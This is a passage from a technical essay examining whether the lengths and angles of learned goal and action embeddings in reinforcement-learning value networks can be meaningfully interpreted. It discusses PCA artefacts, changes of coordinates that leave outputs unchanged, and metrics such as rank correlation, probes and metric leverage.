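Two things could still have prevented the result. Training maximises the product |f| cos θ rather than the cosine alone, so when values are negative, a better-aligned action can have the lower value if its embedding is longer. The actor could also have settled on a poor action, since training improves its output by small adjustments and may stop at an action that beats only similar ones. The finding therefore indicates that the actor had trained properly and that differences in |f| did not outweigh differences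 in angle. Hong and colleagues conclude more broadly that the result validates their hypothesis that f captures the dynamics of the environment.

A random action is also a weak baseline. If only the direction of a move matters, a policy that is always 60 degrees off the best direction still does better than two-thirds of random moves. Testing whether the critic has learned the maze would require an optimal action computed without the network, such as the first step of a shortest route on the map.

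### What PCA does to the length of an arrow

The trend in length does not have this circularity, but PCA can distort it in several ways. The most direct is that PCA discards 14 of the 16 dimensions, which can shorten a vector but never lengthen it. Suppose a goal embedding has coordinates 3, 4 and 12 along the first three components and 0 along the rest. Its real length is 13, but the plot shows an arrow of length 5. A second embedding, with coordinates 6 and 8 along the first two components and 0 along the rest, has length 10 both in reality and in the plot, so the shorter vector gets the longer arrow.

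The size of this effect depends on how much of the variation the first two components capture, which Hong and colleagues do not report for the maze. In a separate test, performance improved steadily as they raised the number of embedding coordinates from 3 to 16. This suggests that the additional coordinates are useful in that setting, though a two-dimensional maze may need fewer.

A second distortion comes from centring. PCA usually begins by subtracting the mean vector from each vector, so an arrow's length then measures distance from the mean instead of from zero. For example, suppose five states are 1 to 5 steps from the goal, and their goal embeddings all point the same way, with lengths equal to those distances. The mean has length 3, so after centring the arrows have lengths 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the state nearest the goal gets an arrow as long as that of the farthest state.

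Centring can also make a very small trend look large. Suppose the goal embeddings at three neighbouring positions are (10, −2), (10, 0) and (10, 2), with the goal at the middle position. Their lengths are 10.2, 10 and 10.2. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), leaves arrows of length 2, 0 and 2, so a 2% difference in length looks like a vector that shrinks to zero at the goal.

Standard PCA software centres the data by default. *sklearn.decomposition.TruncatedSVD*, a related method in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, does not, "contrary to PCA", according to its manual page. Hong and colleagues do not state which software they used or whether they centred. The pattern they describe offers a weak clue. If the goal is at the end of one arm, the mean embedding probably resembles those partway along the route, and centring would put the shortest arrows there rather than at the goal. A steady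 decline in length all the way to the goal would then suggest uncentred vectors. If they did centre, the picture has a further flaw, because each φ arrow shows φ minus the mean, while the angle to f refers to φ itself.

PCA's directions also depend only on φ, not on f. For example, φ might vary between −5 and 5 in its first coordinate and between 0 and 1 in its second, while f is always 0 in the first coordinate. The first coordinate would then have no effect on any Q-value, because f multiplies it by zero. But it would account for most of the variation in φ, so it would largely determine the arrows.

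These distortions don't affect a length computed directly from all 16 coordinates. Hong and colleagues may have looked at such lengths too, but they cite the plot as their evidence.

### Patterns from smoothness alone

PCA can also produce orderly pictures from data that lack the structure the pictures suggest. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's work on recordings that change smoothly over time or space. PCA turns such data into wave-like components even if the recordings contain no waves, and plotting one component against another often gives a shape that seems meaningful. Dyer and Kording write that any such result "is compatible with a large family of potential realities".

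A random walk is an extreme example, because its steps have no direction or purpose. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives that after t of n steps, the walk's coordinate on the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and confirms this with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Over the whole walk, the first component therefore traces half a wave and the second traces a full wave. Because cos 2u = 2 cos²u − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth, U-shaped parabola, even though the steps are random.

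The lengths in this picture are just as misleading. In a long random walk the second wave is half as high as the first. If the first has height 1, the distance from the centre of the plot is 1.12 at the start of the walk, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1.12 again at the end. If the midpoint were marked as a goal, the arrows would get shorter towards it from both sides.

The same effect appears in maps of genetic variation. In many species, neighbouring populations are genetically more alike than distant ones. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, explain that this similarity creates periodic shapes in geographic maps of principal components, and that these shapes can obscure or resemble the traces of particular migrations. A grid of maze positions is closely analogous, because a neural network tends to compute similar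 embeddings for neighbouring positions. Some of the order in the arrow plot may come from this smoothness rather than from anything the network learned about the goal.

Researchers have used two kinds of evidence to tell real structure from these artefacts. The first is the form of the components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the typical artefact as a series of waves with different frequencies, where the slower waves account for more of the variation. It argues that its own plots of learned embeddings do not fit this description, since they separate atomic nuclei with even proton numbers from those with odd ones. The second is agreement with a measurement that does not involve PCA. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) interprets the turning points in a PCA plot of training as meaningful only because a separate measure of the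 model's errors showed the same trends. For the maze, a useful comparison would be the same arrow plot for a network with untrained weights.

Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *XLVIN*, although they too judged the result by eye. Their agent plans routes through mazes of 8 by 8 cells, and its network computes an embedding of 10 numbers for each state. The agent trained first on mazes with the goal one step away, and the distance increased by one step each time it solved 95% of its last 1,000 attempts. Deac and colleagues projected the embeddings of one test maze to three dimensions with PCA and coloured each state by its distance to the goal.

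Before reinforcement learning, when the network had learned only to predict the effect of moves, the projected states formed a regular grid. After the ninth level, the grid had changed so that states nearer to the goal lay closer to the goal's embedding. The earlier plot serves as a baseline, which makes it more plausible that the change came from learning to reach goals. This plot is also less sensitive to centring than the arrow plot, because subtracting the same mean from two points doesn't change the distance between them. However, discarding seven dimensions can make distant states look close together, and Deac and colleagues don't quantify how closely embedding distance matches the number of steps.

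### Why t-SNE and UMAP are worse for this purpose

Two other popular methods for plotting embeddings, t-SNE and UMAP, are less suitable for reading lengths or distances. PCA at least applies one fixed linear rule to every vector, while t-SNE and UMAP search for a layout that keeps neighbours together. *Dimensionality Reduction Playground*, a web guide to these methods, explains that UMAP builds a graph linking each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points to keep close ones close. One setting controls how many neighbours count. Another controls how tightly points may cluster, and changing it changes the distances on the page even though the embeddings are the same.

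t-SNE converts distances into probabilities, with one formula for the original vectors and another for the plot. In the original space the similarity of two points falls off as a bell curve, for example as exp(−x²/2) at distance x. On the page it falls off more slowly, as 1/(1 + y²) at distance y. If each similarity on the page had to equal the original one, distances of 1, 2 and 3 would become 0.8, 2.5 and 9.4. The full method also rescales the similarities and has to compromise between many pairs, so the actual stretching varies from place to place.

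Neither t-SNE nor UMAP has a meaningful zero point, because shifting the whole layout leaves the distances between its points unchanged and fits the data equally well. The length and direction of an arrow from the origin to a point are therefore arbitrary, so a t-SNE or UMAP version of the maze figure could not show whether φ shrinks near the goal. It could still show whether similar states form groups.

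### The figure's place in the paper

Hong and colleagues present the maze as a toy example to illustrate their intuition. Their main evidence comes from simulated robot tasks, where they compared how quickly agents learned with the bilinear value network and with a single network that processes the state, action and goal together. They report in the text that the bilinear network needed less data on four of eight robot-arm tasks, though the caption to the learning curves gives five, and on six of eight robot-hand tasks. It roughly matched the alternatives on the rest.

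To test how agents adapt to new goals, they trained them on goals on one side of the workspace, or near its centre, and then continued training on the goals they had left out. Their network adapted faster than the single network in every case they tried, including a sliding task where its success rate on the original goals had been 48% before the switch, compared with 81% for the single network. Agents learned less well when φ took the action and the goal instead of the state and the goal, or when both factors took the goal.

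These experiments are good evidence that the design helps an agent learn, and they do not rely on the arrow plot. They do not establish how to interpret the arrows, because an agent could learn quickly whether its network represented distance in the length of φ, in the angle or in both. Hong and colleagues froze f in one test and concluded from the results that training had not fully separated the two roles.

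## The same values from different vectors

Hong and colleagues suggest one possible reason why training had not fully separated f from φ. Multiplying f by a number λ and dividing φ by λ leaves every value the same, so the values alone cannot determine the scale of either vector. This rescaling does not affect a check of lengths or angles, because it changes neither the trend in length nor any angle. But because each value is a dot product of f and φ, other changes to the vectors can also preserve every value while erasing or reversing the trend in length, or changing which action is best aligned.

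### A change of coordinates

A square matrix A turns each vector into another one by a fixed rule that can rotate, stretch and shear. If A is invertible, a second matrix A⁻¹ undoes the rule. Replace every goal embedding φ by Aφ, and every action embedding f by A⁻ᵀf, where A⁻ᵀ is A⁻¹ with its rows and columns swapped. The new dot product is

(A⁻ᵀf)·(Aφ) = fᵀA⁻¹Aφ = f·φ

because A⁻¹ and A cancel. With 16 coordinates, A has 256 entries. Rotations use up 120 of these degrees of freedom and change no lengths or angles. Overall scale, the factor that Hong and colleagues mention, uses one more. The other 135 change the lengths of vectors relative to each other, or the angles between them. Lengths and angles are therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that two models with identical outputs can disagree about them.

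To see how this affects alignment, let the goal embedding be φ = (1, 0) and the embeddings of two actions be f₁ = (−1, 1) and f₂ = (−2, 1). Their values are −1 and −2, so the first action is better. It is also better aligned, at 135 degrees to φ compared with 153 for the second.

Adding the first coordinate of each action embedding to its second gives (−1, 0) and (−2, −1). To preserve the values, we subtract the second coordinate of each goal embedding from its first, which leaves φ at (1, 0). The values are still −1 and −2, but the angles become 180 and 153 degrees, so the better action is now the worse aligned one. The values for other goals are also unchanged. For example, both actions have a value of −1 for the goal embedding (0, −1), and they still do after it becomes (1, −1).

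In a third set of coordinates, the best action is always the best aligned. This choice of A turns the two action embeddings into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the goal embedding into (−1, −2), whose entries are the two values. Since both action embeddings have length 1, the action with the higher value has the higher cosine for this goal and for any other. With 16 coordinates, the same construction works for up to 16 actions in a state, provided that no action's embedding is a weighted sum of the others. So whether the best action is the best aligned can depend entirely on the coordinates.

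### A different rescaling at every state

In a bilinear value network, the matrix A can differ from state to state. The network always multiplies f(s,a) by φ(s,g) for the same s, and both factors receive s as an input, so a matrix A(s) cancels just as a fixed A does. In the older design f(s,a)·φ(g), the goal embedding doesn't depend on the state, so it can't compensate for a matrix that does, and the same A must apply in every state. Giving φ the state as an extra input makes the bilinear value network more expressive, but it also makes the vectors harder to interpret.

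The simplest A(s) is one positive number per state. For example, we can choose a goal g₀ and, at each state where φ(s,g₀) is not zero, divide the embeddings of all goals by |φ(s,g₀)| and multiply the embeddings of all actions by the same number. The embedding of g₀ then has length 1 at all of those states, and every value for every goal is unchanged.

The table applies this to the corridor agent with γ = 0.98. All three versions give the same values and keep the best action at 180 degrees to the goal embedding.

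| Steps to the goal | Best value | Version 1: lengths of φ and f | Version 2: lengths of φ and f | Version 3: lengths of φ and f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3.88 | 3.88 and 1 | 1 and 3.88 | 0.26 and 15.1 |
| 2 | −1.98 | 1.98 and 1 | 1 and 1.98 | 0.51 and 3.92 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The goal embedding gets shorter towards the goal in version 1, stays the same length in version 2 and gets longer in version 3. The earlier argument for long goal embeddings in the maze depended on the action embeddings having similar lengths, but the same values can also come from action embeddings of different lengths.

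Checking more goals is of limited help, because multiplying by a full matrix A(s) can change the ratio between the lengths of two goals' embeddings at a state, while multiplying by a single number per state cannot. If the embeddings of 16 goals at a state are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some A(s) gives all of them length 1. A rotation that varies from state to state could also scramble the directions of the arrows in a plot like the maze figure without changing any length or any angle between f and φ.

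This freedom has limits. No matrix can lengthen a zero vector, and if φ(s,g₀) is zero, every action has a value of 0 there. Close to such a point the direction of φ is unstable, so an ordinary smooth network would struggle to reproduce the rescaled vectors. The algebra proves that the values do not require a particular trend in length, but it does not establish how likely training is to produce one.

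### Cosine similarity in recommender systems

Recommender systems have the same problem. Many of them learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. Engineers then often measure how similar two items are by the cosine between their vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out what this cosine means in linear models, whose solutions they could write down exactly.

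The answer depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large numbers during training. One common version penalises the product of the two learned matrices. With this penalty, multiplying any coordinate of the item vectors by a constant and dividing the matching user coordinate by it changes the cosines but not the predictions or the penalty. When the model has as many coordinates as items, one choice of constants makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, so each item resembles only itself. Another choice gives quite different similarities with the same predictions.

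Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained models with 50 coordinates. Three moderate rescalings of one solution produced very different pictures of which items were alike. They judged these pictures by eye, but knew the true clusters because they had generated the data.

The cosine between a user and an item corresponds to the cosine between a goal and an action, and it also depends on the constants. When every item resembles only itself, all the item vectors have length 1, so ranking items for a user by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by predicted interest, as it did for the actions at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

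In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested this kind of change on trained image classifiers. Cain applied an invertible matrix to the vectors in one layer and its inverse to the next layer's weights, which left the predictions unchanged. In a network that recognises digits, the cosine between two images' vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a network trained on colour photographs, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others gave 37% of the images a different nearest neighbour. Both networks were small. Cain also chose the matrices, so the figures show how much the geometry can change, not how much it varies between training runs.

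### What the outputs do fix

A change of coordinates does not change the predicted values or anything computed from them, including the ranking of actions and the gaps between their values. The sign of the cosine also stays the same, because it is the sign of the value. An angle wider than 90 degrees therefore stays wider than 90 degrees, but it can otherwise take almost any size. In the two-action example, multiplying the second coordinate of f by 100 puts the actions at 90.6 and 91.1 degrees, and multiplying it by 0.01 puts both within a degree of 180.

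Some facts about the vectors are also the same in all coordinates. For example, one goal's embedding at a state may be three times another's. But then the first goal's value is three times the second's for every action, which is already visible in the outputs.

One could try to repair the length of φ by correcting for the action embeddings. Let E[ffᵀ] be the average, over the actions in a state, of the matrix that multiplies each coordinate of f by every other. The quantity

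φᵀE[ffᵀ]φ

is the same in all coordinates. In the original version of the two-action example, with both actions equally likely, E[ffᵀ] has the rows (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1), and the result is 2.5. After the shear the rows are (2.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), and the result is again 2.5. The reason is that φᵀffᵀφ is (f·φ)², so the whole expression is the mean squared value over the actions, here (1 + 4)/2. It will grow with distance whenever the values do, and it adds nothing to a check of the outputs.

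Cain recommends *whitening*, which means choosing coordinates so that the average of hhᵀ over a set of vectors h is the identity matrix. This gives a definite length, but the length depends on which vectors one whitens. Whitening the action embeddings makes |φ| the square root of the mean squared value, about 1.58 in the example. Whitening the goal embeddings instead can erase differences in length. For example, if two equally common goals have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 10), both end up with a length of 1.41.

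A reinforcement-learning method called forward-backward representations includes whitening in its training. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) train a vector F for the agent's situation and a vector B for each possible destination. The dot product F·B estimates how much time the agent will spend at the destination, relative to how often that destination appears in the data. They point out that multiplying B by an invertible matrix and F by its inverse transpose leaves the policies and estimated values unchanged. They therefore add a training term that pushes the average of BBᵀ towards the identity matrix, though this still allows F and B to be rotated together. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) also uses such a term.

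With one coordinate per destination, the term makes |B| equal 1/√ρ in an exact solution, where ρ is the destination's share of the data. The length of B therefore depends on how common the destination is, not on how far the agent is from it. A destination that makes up 1% of the data has a vector of length 10, and one that makes up 25% has length 2.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes how far the outputs determine the embeddings in models that turn dot products into probabilities, as language models do when they predict the next word. If two such models have the same number of coordinates and give identical probabilities, one invertible matrix turns the input embeddings of one into those of the other. Its inverse transpose does the same for the word vectors, apart from a shift common to all of them. This requires the vectors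 to span the whole space, a condition called diversity. The outputs then determine the embeddings up to an unknown invertible matrix.

In a bilinear value network, if 16 actions in one state have linearly independent embeddings, their values for a goal give 16 linear equations for the 16 coordinates of φ(s,g), with exactly one solution. Once those action embeddings are fixed, the values determine the embedding of every goal at that state, so the only remaining freedom is the choice of A(s).

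If a state has only four actions, diversity fails, and the vectors can vary even more without changing the values. Four action embeddings span at most four of the 16 dimensions, and anything added to φ in the other 12 has no effect on any value. For example, suppose we append a zero to both action embeddings in the two-action example and change φ from (1, 0) to (1, 0, 5). The values are still −1 and −2, but φ is about five times as long, and the angles change from 135 and 153 degrees to 98 and 100.

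Two trained networks will rarely agree exactly, and near agreement can guarantee less about how their embeddings are related. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose probabilities have arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet no invertible matrix maps one model's embeddings to the other's. Such pairs can exist because KL divergence gives very little weight to outcomes to which both models assign extremely low probability. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small mean squared difference between the models' scores implies a nearly linear relation between their embeddings, though the guarantee weakens if some directions of the embedding hardly affect the scores. Value networks are closer to this second case because they normally train on squared errors in the values, but the theorem does not cover them.

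### How training selects coordinates

Several parts of training, however, favour some coordinates over others. One is *weight decay*, a penalty on the squares of the weights. If f and φ were single numbers with a product of −4, the penalty would be 1 + 16 = 17 for lengths of 1 and 4, but only 4 + 4 = 8 for lengths of 2 and 2. For whole matrices, penalising the two factors separately favours solutions in which each direction is equally strong in both. Steck and colleagues show that this makes the solution of their linear model unique up to rotation, so its cosines are well defined. They leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity.

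Some evidence suggests that real networks end up balanced in this way. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) studied image classifiers in which each layer's weight matrix is the product of two smaller matrices. For a given product, the weight-decay penalty is at its minimum only when the factors are balanced. The penalty stayed at this minimum throughout training, across a range of sizes and starting points. Weight decay can also change the product itself. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024), stronger decay on a network's attention layers produced lower-rank matrices.

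Gradient descent has a bias even without a penalty. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) analyses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It proves that for two consecutive linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant throughout training. If f and φ each end in a linear layer, the same calculation applies to those two layers, because the dot product joins them directly.

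Gradient flow preserves an initial imbalance. Suppose it trains two positive numbers to have a product of 6. If they start at 1 and 1, they end at 2.45 and 2.45. If they start at 3 and 1, the difference of their squares stays at 8, and they end at 3.35 and 1.79. Both pairs fit the target perfectly, and their final sizes differ only because of where they started. With steps of ordinary size, the difference of squares is preserved only approximately. Du and colleagues proved for matrix factorisation that the imbalance stays small if the steps shrink quickly enough. Their proofs do not cover optimisers such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately.

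Neither bias determines the length of φ at each state, because both concern the weight matrices, which all states share, while a rescaling that varies between states can arise in the earlier, nonlinear layers. If training instead penalised the squared lengths of the embeddings themselves, then for a state with one goal and one action, f and φ would point in opposite directions and each have length √|Q|. In the corridor, |φ| would then be 1.97 at four steps from the goal, 1.41 at two and 1 at one. The length would track distance only because the penalty had divided the value equally between the two vectors.

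The choice of coordinates also affects how well a network learns. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, inserted a fixed matrix that compressed an agent's internal vectors to a few coordinates. They proved that if the matrix has perpendicular columns of length 1, gradient descent behaves as it would if the network learned the compressed vectors directly. A matrix without this property distorts the updates. When they used eight coordinates in a simulated humanoid task, a matrix of random Gaussian numbers led to rapidly growing vectors and worse performance, while the perpendicular version trained reliably.

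Scale may explain much of that gap. Todorov and Sabatelli give 256 as a typical width for the internal vectors, and at that width a standard Gaussian matrix has columns about 16 times as long as those of the perpendicular version. Whether or not scale is the cause, the choice of coordinates affects training even though it doesn't change what a network can represent.

Normalising the vectors during training limits the freedom more directly. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem comes from training with dot products and then measuring cosines. He argues that if training keeps the item vectors at length 1, the coordinates cannot be stretched, because stretching would change those lengths. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training does not help, because the stretching has already changed the angles.

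The argument is sound when the vectors are varied enough, but Bouhsine claims slightly more than that in the proof. For example, the unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 turns them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but are 60 degrees apart. With a large and varied set of vectors, only rotations keep every length at 1. In a value network that normalises both f and φ, the values determine the cosines however varied the vectors are.

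Embeddings are safer still to interpret when the model defines value as a negative distance. In the Hilbert representation of Park, Kreiman and Levine, rotating all the embeddings or shifting them by the same amount changes no distance, and no other change of coordinates preserves every possible distance. The distances between embeddings and the angles between displacements are therefore identifiable, but the length of a single embedding is not. For example, if each cell in a corridor is embedded at its own number, cell 3 has length 3 and the goal, cell 7, has length 7. Moving the origin to the goal changes these lengths to 4 and 0, but the distance between the two cells is still 4. In Hong and colleagues' variant, which defines value as −|f(s,a) − φ(s,g)|, the shift can differ from state to state.

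### A trend that recurs across seeds

Suppose a researcher trains ten bilinear value networks from different random seeds, and in all ten |φ| decreases as the state gets closer to the goal. This would be much stronger evidence than a single plot, because ten matching trends would be very unlikely if training produced an arbitrary A(s). Something in the training procedure must make this trend more likely, so the researcher could reasonably expect to see it in an eleventh network.

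Even if all ten networks showed the trend, it would not follow that accurate values require it, because each network has a rescaled counterpart with exactly the same values and a constant |φ|. The trend would come from the training procedure. Running more seeds would not show which part of the procedure is responsible, since the runs would share nearly all of it, including the architecture, the optimiser, the reward and the rule for drawing the initial weights.

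Researchers could investigate what causes the trend by changing the weight decay, switching the optimiser, or starting the last layer of f at ten times its usual scale, and keeping only the networks whose values remain equally accurate. If the trend disappears without weight decay, weight decay was probably producing it. They could also train copies of f and φ to reproduce the rescaled vectors of version 2 as closely as possible, then resume ordinary training. If |φ| began to fall towards the goal again, training would be favouring the trend. If |φ| stayed flat, the original trend would more likely have come from the initial weights or the path that training took.

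## Measuring whether embeddings track distance

Comparing the trend across ten networks requires a number that summarizes it in each network and a set of true distances to check against. In a grid maze, breadth-first search finds these distances. It labels the goal 0, every cell one move away 1, every remaining cell one move from those 2, and so on. Robot tasks rarely allow an exact count, so researchers often use the number of steps to the goal in a recording. In a deterministic task, that number can't be lower than the true distance, but it may be much higher.

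In a bilinear value network, the quantity to compare with this list is the length of φ(s,g), and in a distance model it is the length of φ(s) − φ(g), called the embedding distance below.

### Curves along a single trip

The simplest check plots the embedding distance, or the value, at each moment of one successful trip. Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, trained an agent on camera images alone, with the value defined as

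Q = γ^|f(φ(o), a) − φ(g)|

where o is the current image and g an image of the goal. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the correct value h steps from the goal is γ^h, so the length in the exponent should count the remaining steps. They plotted Q for a ball that travelled through a U-shaped maze and reached its goal after four seconds, or 40 steps. The curve followed γ^h. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the current image and the goal image, by contrast, barely changed until the ball was almost there.

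The formula makes Q exponential by design, so the informative result is that the exponent matched the step count. But a successful trip is a favourable case, because the agent learned to choose actions with a high Q, and a badly wrong Q would probably have sent it the wrong way. The same agent had trouble reaching goals deep in the other leg of the U, and Florensa and colleagues suspect that it had explored too little to link distant states. A curve from a successful trip can't show such gaps.

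Pflueger and Sukhatme (2020), in *Plan-Space State Embeddings for Improved Reinforcement Learning*, reduced a similar comparison to a number. For each demonstration, they took the path length y and the embedding distance d between its two ends. The scale of an embedding is arbitrary, so they multiplied every d by the constant that best fit the distances to the path lengths, Σdy/Σd², and recorded the remaining errors. They trained five networks per configuration, computed these errors on the training demonstrations, and kept the best network for later experiments. This is a sensible way to pick a network, but the error of the best of five on its own training data makes the method look more accurate than it is.

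In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) present smooth curves as an advantage of Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), a method for learning from videos of people doing everyday tasks. They trained a network on about 72,000 short clips and defined the value as minus the embedding distance between the current frame and the clip's final frame. They prove that if this value is exact, the distance must fall at every step of a shortest route. To test this on real videos, they plotted the distance to the final frame and counted "bumps", the steps where it rose. VIP's curves had far fewer bumps than those of earlier networks, even on recordings of a robot arm, which VIP had never trained on.

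The bumps mattered for control. Ma and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm a picture of the goal and a planner that looked for actions that would reduce the embedding distance to it. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 44% when the planner searched harder. With other networks, searching harder often gave worse results, presumably because the planner found more false low points in the distance. When a policy learned from demonstrations and used the embeddings only as inputs, VIP reached 53.6% and R3M, an earlier network trained on the same videos, reached 55.9%, so VIP's advantage in planning didn't come simply from more informative embeddings.

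A smooth curve is weak evidence about distance. It covers only the states that someone passed through on the way to the goal, and a network that encoded only the time elapsed since the start of the video would produce a perfect one. A bump can also be correct, since a person who walks back to fetch a tool really does get farther from finishing. Ma and colleagues also compared changes in embedding distance with a hand-written reward that used the true positions of the robot and objects. The two agreed closely from at least one of three camera angles on 8 of 12 tasks, so agreement may have been poor from the other angles on some of those tasks.

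### The share of steps at which value rises

Ahn and colleagues measure the *order consistency ratio*, the share of steps along an optimal path at which the value rises. Using optimal paths avoids penalising a network for drops in value caused by a demonstrator's detours.

The ratio compares only neighbouring states, so it can be misleadingly low or high. Suppose a path has 100 states, and one network's value rises by 1 per step, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The value then goes up at only about 64% of steps, although the overall trend is almost perfect. In another network, the value climbs steadily from 51 to 100 over the first half of the path, drops to 1, and then climbs to 50 at the goal. The ratio is 99%, because the value rises at 98 of 99 steps, but an agent that always moved to a higher value would stop at the peak in the middle of the path.

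To reduce ordering errors far from the goal, Ahn and colleagues train the value on blocks of several actions, called options, and compute each target from the state at the end of the block. In the corridor with γ = 0.98, the values at 200 and 195 steps from the goal differ by only 0.09. If a block of five steps counts as one, they differ by 0.45, so an error must be about five times as large to reverse their order. Ahn and colleagues report that using options made the orderings more consistent. However, Hyeon and colleagues showed with their cube-moving tasks that control can be poor even when the ordering is perfect.

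### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number with its position in the sorted list, then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. It is 1 if embedding distance and step count put all states in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite. It suits discounted values because they level off with distance without changing order. It handles the two networks above better than the order consistency ratio does. The rank correlation between value and progress along the path is above 0.99 for the noisy network and −0.5 for the one with the drop.

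For the same reason, it doesn't measure spacing. A network that placed states at 1, 2 and 1,000 units from the goal would score 1 even if the true distances were 1, 2 and 3.

The choice of pairs can matter even more. Suppose a model ignores walls, and that its ordering is correct except for a share p of pairs on opposite sides of a thin wall. These pairs appear to be the closest of all but are really the farthest apart. The correlation is then

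ρ = 1 − 6p(1 − p)

If the wall separates 2% of the pairs, the model scores 0.88 even though it gets each of those pairs as wrong as possible. If the wall separates 1%, the model scores 0.94. A high correlation over randomly chosen pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model accounts for walls, unless many of the pairs have a wall between them.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a known quantity, such as the agent's position or its distance to the goal, from frozen embeddings. Researchers usually score it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average value, and negative for worse ones.

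Linear probes avoid the problem of arbitrary coordinates. If an invertible matrix changes all the embeddings, a linear probe can undo the change in its own weights and predict exactly as well as before. (This holds only approximately if training penalises large weights.) But this also means that a successful probe shows only that the number of steps can be extracted from the embedding, not that lengths or distances in the embedding follow it.

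A flexible probe might also learn to compute distances that the embeddings don't encode. Given enough examples, a neural network can learn to predict path lengths in one maze from raw coordinates, even though the coordinates contain no information about the walls. Probing the embeddings is therefore informative only when compared with probing the raw inputs or an untrained network.

### Information that barely affects distance

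*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, August 2026) reports a large gap between probes and distances. It examines models that compute an embedding of an image and predict how each action will change that embedding. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a model that predicts embeddings instead of pixels. To plan, the system tries out many action sequences in the model and ranks them by how close the predicted final embedding is to the embedding of a goal image, so embedding distance serves as a value.

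Hu and colleagues compared two existing models. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns its image embedding from scratch, with a training term that spreads the embeddings evenly in all directions so that they don't collapse to a single point. DINO-WM takes its embeddings from a pretrained image network. They computed the rank correlation between embedding distance and distance in the variables that describe the task, using over a million pairs of held-out images per task. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into a given position and angle, the correlation was 0.13 for LeWM and 0.70 for DINO-WM. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it was 0.00 for LeWM and 0.46 for DINO-WM.

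This distance is measured in state variables, not in steps. On the two navigation tasks, Two-Room and PointMaze, the variables are the position of the agent or ball, so the target is straight-line distance, and two points directly across a wall from each other count as close.

Linear probes recovered most of the variables from both models. On Push-T, LeWM had a higher average R² than DINO-WM (0.92 versus 0.87) but a much lower correlation. The main exception was the gripper's angle in Cube. A probe on LeWM predicted one component of that angle less accurately than the mean value would. This can't fully explain the correlation of 0.00, because seven of the nine variables had an R² above 0.9.

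Hu and colleagues explain the gap with *metric leverage*, the average contribution of one embedding direction to the squared distance between two randomly chosen embeddings. If c and c′ are the coordinates of two independent embeddings along a direction with variance λ, the average of (c − c′)² is 2λ. A direction with little variance therefore has little leverage, regardless of what it encodes.

For example, suppose an embedding has two independent coordinates. The first is irrelevant to the task and has a standard deviation of 1. The second stores a block's position with a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear probe recovers the position exactly by multiplying the second coordinate by 10. But that coordinate contributes only 1% of the average squared distance, and if both coordinates are normally distributed, the ordinary correlation between squared embedding distance and squared distance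 in position is about 0.01. Hu and colleagues prove that such a correlation can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a linear probe is perfect.

Enough irrelevant coordinates can make the correlation low even when the relevant ones aren't small. LeWM's embeddings have 192 coordinates, and Push-T has six state variables. If all 192 directions had equal variance and six of them held the state, the formula in the proof would give a correlation of 0.18, not far from the 0.13 that Hu and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 0.10 for Two-Room, where they measured 0.41, so the real embeddings can't all have variance spread this evenly.

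Shrinking a coordinate of one vector in a bilinear value network leaves every output the same if the other vector compensates. Here the planner uses the embedding distance directly, so nothing compensates, and the scaling of the coordinates affects which actions it chooses.

### Does correcting the distances improve planning?

To test whether the distances matter, Hu and colleagues added a term to LeWM's training and called the result SCALE. At each training step it samples 4,096 pairs of images, half from the same short clip and half from different recordings, and computes

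L = 1 − corr(squared embedding distance, squared state distance)

with the ordinary correlation. Minimising L pulls the two kinds of distance into line. Training needs the true state variables from the simulator, but planning uses only images, as before.

A control called Aux used the same variables but replaced the correlation term with a small extra network trained to predict them from the embedding. This makes the state easier to recover without requiring it to affect distances. The table gives each model's rank correlation, followed by its planning success with one of two search methods, averaged over five search budgets.

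| Task | LeWM | Aux | SCALE | DINO-WM |
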